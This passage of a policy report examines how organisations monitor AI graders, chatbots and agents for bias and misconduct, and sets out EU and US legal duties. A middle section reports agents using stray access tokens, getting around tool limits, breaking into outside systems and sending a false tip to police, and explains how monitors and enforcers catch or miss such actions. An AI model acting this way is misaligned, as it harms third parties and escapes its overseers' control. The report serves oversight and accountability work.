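| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

A grader that is good at recognising stereotypes about women can therefore be poor at recognising those about Hispanic people, so an office would have to check it separately for each group. The smallest model in the table did badly throughout, and an office that grades a million conversations will be tempted to use a cheap model. All the models in the table are from 2024. Current ones are much more capable and may agree with people more closely, but an office can't assume this for its own rubric.

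Even the 0.86 correlation for gender doesn't give the false positive rate, which matters most when the harm is rare. The correlation comes from 50 pairs that the researchers chose to cover the whole range of ratings, so clear stereotypes were far more common among them than in real traffic. It also measures agreement only with the raters' average opinion, and people disagree about which stereotypes are harmful.

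To check an answer to a legal question, the grader needs facts that may not be in the conversation. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can challenge an American lender's rule because it turns away more women than men. The answer under federal credit rules changed on July 21, 2026, and some state laws still differ from the federal rules. The grader needs both the date and the state to determine whether the chatbot was right.

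*A Survey of Large Language Models for Law* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023; current version covers research up to July 2026) describes the same difficulty in AI systems that do legal work. Such a system has to find relevant material, establish its legal status in the relevant jurisdiction at the relevant time, and check that it supports each claim in the answer. Studies often measure only one of these and call the result reliability. A grader that decides whether a chatbot's advice is lawful is also doing legal work, although the survey isn't about graders.

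The survey also proposes explicit rules for when a system should search again, pass a question to a person or decline to answer. A rubric could similarly include "can't tell" as an answer. Its questions could also be about facts instead of verdicts, such as which deadline the chatbot gave. A lawyer or a simple rule monitor could then compare those facts with the law.

### Measuring political bias in real traffic

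Political bias is a good test of the method because people don't agree on what a neutral answer looks like. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets out a rubric with five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when there are several legitimate ones
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

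OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Its grader, GPT-5 Thinking, scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. The company's newest models scored about 30% lower than the previous ones, and strongly worded liberal questions biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did. The test doesn't require information about anyone's politics, because the slant is in the questions.

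OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate what it meant by objectivity, and even these didn't score zero. Perhaps the rubric is too strict for any answer to score zero, or the grader marks bias where there is none. Either way, the scores are more useful for comparing two models than for judging one alone.

OpenAI then applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. This is a share of all responses, including recipes and code, and OpenAI acknowledges that it is low partly because people rarely ask about politics. If 1% of responses concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean bias in 1% of the political ones.

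If this figure is the raw share of responses that the grader flagged, the grader's false positive rate must also have been very low, so missed cases are more of a concern here than false alarms. OpenAI's post doesn't give the sample size, the score that counted as a sign of bias, or the share of biased answers that the grader catches. Without these, an outsider can't tell whether bias was rare or the threshold was high.

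The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a different method, asking users whether an answer seems slanted. Hall, one of the researchers, suggests that companies could use the responses to adjust their models so that more people trust them. He also thinks the political quizzes other researchers have given chatbots don't mimic how people use them. Users' perceptions are easy to collect, but an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes the facts, so a company that followed these perceptions closely might make its model more popular but less truthful.

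By 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was also publishing scores for political even-handedness. Its Transparency Hub lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 97.9% when software calls the model directly and 99.0% on Anthropic's own website, where standing instructions tell the model to engage even-handedly. The previous model, Sonnet 5, scored 86.2% and 95.7%. Anthropic doesn't present these as rates for real conversations, so they aren't a basis for updating OpenAI's traffic estimate. The gap between Sonnet 5's two scores suggests that a company that builds a product on a model should measure that product itself, because its instructions may be different.

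### What an agent does matters more than what it writes

An agent is a language model that can use software tools, for example to open files, run commands or fill in web forms. Suppose the welfare office's agent handles a change of address and tells the claimant, "Your address is now up to date." The office's log might look like this.

| Time | Action | Permission for this task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
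| 10:02 | read claim 501 | yes | done |
| 10:03 | read claim 502 | no | done |
| 10:04 | change address on claim 501 | yes | done |

The message is true and polite, and a grader that read only the conversation would give it full marks even though the agent opened a stranger's file. A log without the permission column wouldn't show the problem either, because the software allowed the access and recorded a success.

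An action log can also make the earlier monitors usable again. If the agent chooses which claims to investigate, each choice is a yes-or-no decision, so the office can compare investigation rates across groups, as long as it has the group data.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes real cases of agents overstepping. All of them arose in evaluations and internal use, so they don't show how often agents misbehave for customers. Anthropic sorts the cases into four categories, in which Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

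The data cases show why logs should record permissions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) summarises one that involved a local government's property map. Claude Mythos 5 came across access tokens in the map's settings file and, with these, sent queries to the server behind it. The tokens were valid, so the queries probably looked like ordinary requests from the server's side. Nobody had given the model the tokens for that purpose, and only a record of what it was allowed to use would show this.

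### A false tip to the police

On the night of July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking an automated test that required it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description of a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

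Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it acknowledged that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions." The company thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude submitted it, according to Bot Mutiny. The police heard about it on October 7, or October 8 by Anthropic's account, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police, who hadn't noticed the tip themselves, then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. If the spam filter had let it through, detectives might have spent part of those two months investigating an invented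 witness.

Detection accounted for nearly all of the delay, and reading the text more carefully might not have shortened it much. The text was a vague offer of information about a case, which would be harmless in a story or a training exercise. It became a false report because the model sent it to a real police force. A monitor that recorded each form submission with its destination could have raised an alarm that night.

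But it would have needed the right rule, because a monitor that checked only for actions Anthropic had forbidden would have had the same gap as the instructions. A monitor that works from a list of permitted actions is safer, because it blocks or reports anything that nobody thought of in advance. However, staff have to keep extending the list as agents take on new work.

Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all of the reported cases when it tested those cases again. This check was necessary, but the company designed the tools with these cases in mind, so the result is weak evidence that they would block new kinds of mistake. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

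### Searching old transcripts

Rare harms are a much harder problem when monitoring agents than chatbots. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems in three cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but missed another set of transcripts from runs with internet access. In August, staff came across that set while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. It contained a fourth break-in, from January.

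Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Screening transcripts in two stages makes sense when incidents are rare. With four incidents in 481 million transcripts, a single grader that wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 would produce about 4,800 false alarms. The first stage can be crude as long as it rarely misses an incident, since the second reviews only the flagged transcripts and can do so slowly and carefully.

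Finding the four known incidents again is only modest evidence that the search would have found others. A reviewer that missed 30% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. The office could test its search more rigorously by planting a few hundred invented incidents among real transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

### Stopping an action before it happens

Reading transcripts afterwards can't undo a form submission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real-time classifier used during tests, which is an enforcer in the terms used earlier. If a model tries to escape its test environment, probes it aggressively or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It probably wouldn't have stopped the police tip, because that test was supposed to use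 live websites.

An enforcer that checks every action needs a very low false positive rate. Suppose the welfare office's agent takes 200 actions per task and the enforcer wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless actions. If its errors are independent, it will stop 18% of harmless tasks. With a false positive rate of 1%, it will stop 87%, and staff will soon want to switch it off. The office could instead let the enforcer block only actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending a letter, making a payment or submitting a form to another organisation, and check the rest afterwards. If a task has five such actions, an enforcer with the 0.1% rate will wrongly stop about 0.5% of harmless tasks.

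## Who must monitor, and who checks the monitor?

Anthropic decided for itself how closely to watch its agents' tests, and the Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only when the company told them. The EU AI Act will take some of these decisions away from companies, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists many hiring and welfare tools among these systems, along with credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. The United States has no general law of this kind, so an American lender's duties depend on its state and on who might sue.

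### The chain of duties in the EU

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the Act that includes the changes Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 made in July 2026. The Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that automatically log events throughout their life. These logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. But the Act sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, so a credit-scoring log might lawfully omit both the applicant's demographic group and whether she repaid.

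The deployer must monitor the system in use, following the provider's instructions. If those instructions don't mention comparing groups, the deployer's duty probably doesn't include it. A bank can fulfil this duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, so the Act may add little to what banks already do. A deployer with reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using it.

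The provider also has to run a post-market monitoring system, which collects and analyses data on the AI system's performance for as long as it is in use. The provider must write a plan for this and include it in the AI system's technical documentation. The data may come from deployers or elsewhere, but the results the provider has to analyse are mostly held by its customers. A software company that wants to know how many borrowers defaulted should have a sales contract that requires the lender to share that data.

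The provider must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. These include breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, as well as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

### One lending pattern, step by step

Suppose a software company sells a credit-scoring model to a bank in January 2028, after the rules for such systems have started to apply. In March, an update to the model cuts approval rates from 60% to 6% in a few neighbourhoods where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. The bank's monitor compares approval rates by neighbourhood, so it needs no data on ethnicity.

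| Date in 2028 | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | The monitor raises an alarm | none for investigating it |
| 10 April | An analyst traces the refusals to the update, and the bank stops using the model | without undue delay |
| 11 April | The bank tells the software company and then the financial supervisor | immediately |
| 26 April | Last day for the company to report the incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
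| 3 May | Last day for the supervisor to act, if the report arrives on 26 April | 7 days after the report |

The company must report a death within 10 days. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several EU countries at once. A model that rejected the same kinds of applicant at banks in three countries might qualify.

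The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on these reports interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours for the bank, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains. If the software company doesn't answer within that time, the bank has to take over the company's reporting duties. The draft covers only serious violations that affect many people, such as a credit-scoring system that excludes people by name or neighbourhood. The invented bank's case therefore fits well, but a single unfair refusal would not.

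A smaller gap would be much harder to classify. Suppose approvals had fallen from 60% to 50%, and the company argued that the new version predicted defaults better. Whether this broke discrimination law would depend on whether the rule was justified, which no monitor can determine. The company would have to make the initial judgement about its own product, despite its interest in finding no breach.

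The week between the alarm and the analyst's discovery is another weak point. The 15 days run from awareness of a serious incident, and the Act doesn't state that an unread alarm counts as awareness. A bank could close this gap by requiring staff, for example, to investigate each alarm within two working days.

Before it has told the authorities, the provider also may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples include reconfiguring the components involved, overwriting data and changing log files. An enforcer that automatically corrects approval rates might hide the original fault, so a deployer that uses one should also log the model's uncorrected decisions.

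### What the authorities can do

The authority can examine the provider's documentation and its training and test data, and can obtain logs on a reasoned request. It can obtain source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other tests have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. Direct access matters because officials can mislead an investigator, as they did in the 2017 Robodebt inquiry.

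If the authority finds that a system breaks the Act, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system. It can also demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but threatens fundamental rights. This power could be important for a model that passes every test its provider chose.

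The market surveillance authority must pass on reports about fundamental rights to the national bodies that protect them, such as equality bodies. Those bodies can ask the authority to organise technical tests. They can also obtain documentation, but since the July 2026 amendments they have to request it through the authority. This spares companies duplicate requests but makes equality bodies depend on how quickly the authority acts. EDRi and its partners count the change among those that weaken or complicate oversight.

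The European Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, oversees systems built into very large online platforms. The high-risk list includes tools for targeting job advertisements, so the Office could become responsible for a system like the one that showed Facebook advertisements for mechanic jobs almost entirely to men.

### Which duties apply now?

Most of this chain does not bind anyone yet.

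| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Already | Bans on certain practices, rules on penalties, the exception for sensitive data in bias checks, and collective lawsuits by consumer organisations under the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Logging, human oversight and deployer duties for listed uses such as hiring, credit and welfare |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices, lifts and toys |
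| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The duties on post-market monitoring and incident reports, which are in a different chapter from the postponed rules, have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they probably don't cover any systems yet, because the rules that make a system "high-risk" don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* likewise treats compliance with the high-risk obligations as postponed.

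The dates also create a lasting exemption. If a company puts a credit model on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will cover it only if its design changes significantly from that date. EDRi argues that this rewards companies for releasing systems early. It could also discourage them from redesigning an old model, even to correct a bias. Discrimination and data protection law still apply to these systems, but neither requires the logs or incident reports that the Act does.

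Several pieces of official guidance are missing too. The Act required the Commission to issue its incident guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and closed the consultation in November, but had not issued a final version by July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The 24-hour limit and the lending example are therefore provisional. The Commission was also due to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amended Act replaces this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, only three months before providers of credit and hiring tools need it. Some deployers, including public bodies and lenders that use credit scoring, will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a system. The template for these assessments is also a draft, described in the European Commission's *Commission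 seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

Some countries don't yet have anyone to receive a report. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities. Almost a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum found that only five had notified the Commission of a designated contact point, and three more were awaiting final national decisions.

### Who sets the threshold?

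The Act doesn't specify how large a gap between groups is too large. Technical standards will fill in some of the detail, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that the EU cited the first such standard for the Act, on quality management, in its Official Journal on 14 October 2026.

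The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. It opened for public comment in October 2026, and the English version listed in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from Germany's standards body, dates from November. Under the draft, a provider has to:

- identify the groups at risk, starting from the list of protected characteristics in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights
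- choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice
- set its tolerances before it tests the system
- record all this in a "bias profile"

Setting tolerances in advance stops a company from measuring a gap of 7 points and then deciding that 8 is acceptable. But the company still chooses the metric and the limit. For the decisions in the welfare table at the start of this report, a company would record a gap of zero if it chose equalized odds and 13 points if it chose statistical parity.

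The draft also requires tests of the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. The American hospital score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so comparing its predictions with actual costs would not have revealed the unequal care that resulted.

People outside the standards committee have seen little of how it makes these choices. The European Ombudsman received a complaint that the Commission had not required the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to publish who the committee's members are and whose interests they represent. The minutes aren't public either. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

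Public comments may also come too late to change the first edition. To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft could skip the final vote after a positive public enquiry and that comments would be left for the next version. If this applies to prEN 18283, companies could start using the standard before anyone has dealt with the objections.

### The federal retreat in the United States

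American law mostly regulates the results of using algorithmic systems. A lender or employer may be liable for discrimination, but no general federal law requires it to monitor its systems, and federal agencies have become much less likely to look for disparate impact.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September, the Associated Press reported. The Justice Department and the consumer finance regulator have since narrowed their own rules, as described earlier.

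Employees can still sue under Title VII, and states can enforce their own laws. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. The state alleged that Earnest's model used the default rate of an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had failed to test the model for disparate impact. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to test its models and report to the state. A lender that stopped monitoring because of the federal changes would therefore take a considerable risk.

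### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion, since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by sex and race, dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group selected at the highest rate.

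The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the published figure might help an applicant sue.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an employer that has posted nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law. The paper calls this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell which explanation applies. The search therefore doesn't show that the 95% of employers without a posted audit report broke the law.

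The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints, but received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

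A rejected applicant rarely knows that software ranked her, so a shortage of complaints was predictable. The law would probably work better if every large employer had to file a statement, including those that say they use no such software. Inspectors could then check a random sample.

### Colorado's broader law

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, covering decisions on credit, jobs, housing and other important matters. As enacted, it required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, assess each high-risk system every year, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination. The EU's 15-day limit is shorter but applies to a narrower class of serious incidents.

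In August 2025, legislators postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 while they negotiated changes. That December, a presidential order against state AI laws singled it out for criticism. The 2024 text is still a useful example of how to design such a law, but a Colorado lender should check which version is in force before relying on any of its duties or defences.

### How long should logs last?

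The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Banks keep theirs with the documents that financial services law already requires. Six months may be too short for a welfare office. The Dutch equality body took 20 months to decide the complaint about Facebook's job advertisements, and investigators needed two years to establish whether a defendant scored by COMPAS had reoffended.

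Keeping every record for years creates privacy risks, so an office could keep some records longer than others. It might keep each claim's inputs, score and model version until the deadline for appeals has passed, and keep monthly totals for each group much longer. The totals would still show when a gap between groups opened. Once someone has complained or the monitor has raised an alarm, the office should stop deleting the records involved.

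### Who pays the auditor, and what may outsiders see?

The Act lets providers of most high-risk systems for hiring, credit and welfare assess their own systems, so these will not need an outside audit before release. When the Act does require an outside assessor, the assessor must be independent of the provider and may not do consultancy work that conflicts with its judgement, but the provider pays for the assessment. New York's rules exclude auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but allow the employer or vendor to pay for the audit. Meta proposed Guidehouse as the firm to check its housing advertisements, and pays it for the work.

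A company that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one and replace a strict one. This is a greater danger than the company paying for the audit, which doesn't by itself make the audit dishonest. An authority could avoid the problem by choosing the auditor and billing the company. The AI Office has similar powers for the systems it supervises. It may appoint independent auditors and recover its costs from a company that has broken the rules.

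Outsiders will see less in Europe than an applicant can see in New York, at least when an employer there complies. Under the draft standard, the bias profile goes only to the authorities, and Napolitano points out that people have no right to know in advance which fairness objective a provider has chosen. They will be able to get an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them, and anyone may complain to an authority, but neither the explanation nor the complaint will give a journalist the approval rates for each group.

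The EU is also building a public database of high-risk systems. Some providers will be able to declare that a tool in a sensitive field is not high-risk, but they will still have to register it. According to EDRi, since the July amendments the public entry no longer has to include their reasons or the countries where they sell the tool. Those details would have helped researchers find doubtful exemptions.

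A reasonable compromise would be to publish the metric, the tolerance, the number of decisions and the result for each large group, while keeping source code and individual records confidential. New York already requires employers to publish much of this, so trade secrecy is a weak argument against disclosure.

### Does measuring bias create evidence against the measurer?

A company that measures bias in its system may produce a document that its opponents later use in court. If it finds bias, it has to choose between an expensive repair and continuing to use a system it knows is biased. In the United States, the repair can also lead to a lawsuit, as it did when New Haven discarded its firefighters' exam results. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company not to measure bias.

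Suppose a lender thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has an unlawful gap. A monitor costs $200,000 and a repair $1 million. If the gap continues for years, a lost lawsuit will cost $10 million, but early repair reduces this to $2 million. A monitor also raises applicants' chance of discovering the gap and winning from 5% to 50%, because they can obtain its reports.

| | Expected cost without a monitor | Expected cost with a monitor |
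|---|---|---|
| Reports usable in court | $150,000 | $800,000 |
| Immunity for lenders that measure and repair | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| Outsiders detect 60% of gaps anyway | $1,800,000 | $860,000 |

For example, in the first row, the cost with a monitor is $200,000 + 0.3 × ($1 million + 0.5 × $2 million). On these invented figures, even a lender with full immunity spends less by not monitoring, because it avoids paying for the monitor and the repair. Monitoring becomes cheaper when outsiders are likely to find the problem anyway. Protection from lawsuits may therefore achieve little without complaints, inspections and outside tests.

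Ignorance also gives less legal protection than the argument suggests. A disparate impact claim doesn't require intent, and a plaintiff can often obtain the company's decisions and calculate the gap herself. Failing to test can count against a company. Massachusetts accused Earnest of failing to test, and Meta lost in the Netherlands partly because it could not show that it was monitoring its algorithm for stereotyping.

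There isn't much direct evidence of how often fear of lawsuits stops companies from measuring bias. Few audits have been published in New York, but weak enforcement could explain that just as easily. Amsterdam was publicly criticized after it measured its model's bias and published the results, while offices that never measure their caseworkers' bias attract little attention. Fear of bad publicity may deter organizations from measuring bias as much as legal risk does.

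### Safe harbours, privilege and mandatory measurement

A safe harbour protects an organisation that follows specified steps. Colorado's 2024 text presumed that a compliant deployer had used reasonable care, and offered a defence to one that found a violation through its own testing and fixed it. The EU's presumption for companies that follow recognised standards works similarly. Such rules give companies a reason to look for violations and some certainty about how much checking is enough.

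The main objection to the safe harbour is that a company can complete the required steps and still harm people. If the company also chooses the metric, it may choose one that its model already passes. Legislators can reduce this problem by letting the safe harbour lower fines without removing victims' right to compensation, and by limiting the protection to problems the company found and repaired promptly.

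American credit law gives lenders a privilege that keeps the results of "self-tests" out of court. In one such test, trained testers pose as borrowers. The lender must take corrective action if the test suggests that a violation probably occurred. The privilege covers only tests that create information unavailable from the lender's application and loan files. A monitor that calculates approval rates from those files would probably not be protected, although it is more useful for continuous checks.

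Companies can instead commission an analysis through their lawyers. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications about legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so a plaintiff may still obtain the system's decisions and repeat the analysis. Extending privilege to all monitoring would encourage frank reports inside companies, but it would also take evidence away from people who already struggle to prove discrimination by a system they can't inspect. A narrower rule could protect an analyst's opinions and draft explanations while leaving the counts of decisions available.

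Requiring all companies to measure bias removes the disadvantage a company faces when it checks and its competitors don't. American mortgage lenders, for example, have long had to collect and report data on applicants' race and sex. In the EU, the exception for sensitive data allows bias checks but does not require them.

Critics object that measurement is expensive, involves collecting sensitive data and tempts companies to improve the reported number without treating anyone better. New York's experience also shows that a duty to measure achieves little if nobody checks who has complied. Such a duty still seems the most promising remedy, as long as a regulator receives the results and inspects a sample. The regulator could give companies a fixed period to repair a gap before fining them, which would preserve some of the benefit of a safe harbour.

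Small lenders would need different treatment. With 200 applications from each of two groups, the 95% margin of error on the gap can be as large as 10 percentage points, so an annual report could easily miss a gap of 5 points. A regulator could pool data from all the small lenders that use the same vendor's model. The vendor would then also have the outcomes it needs for its own monitoring.
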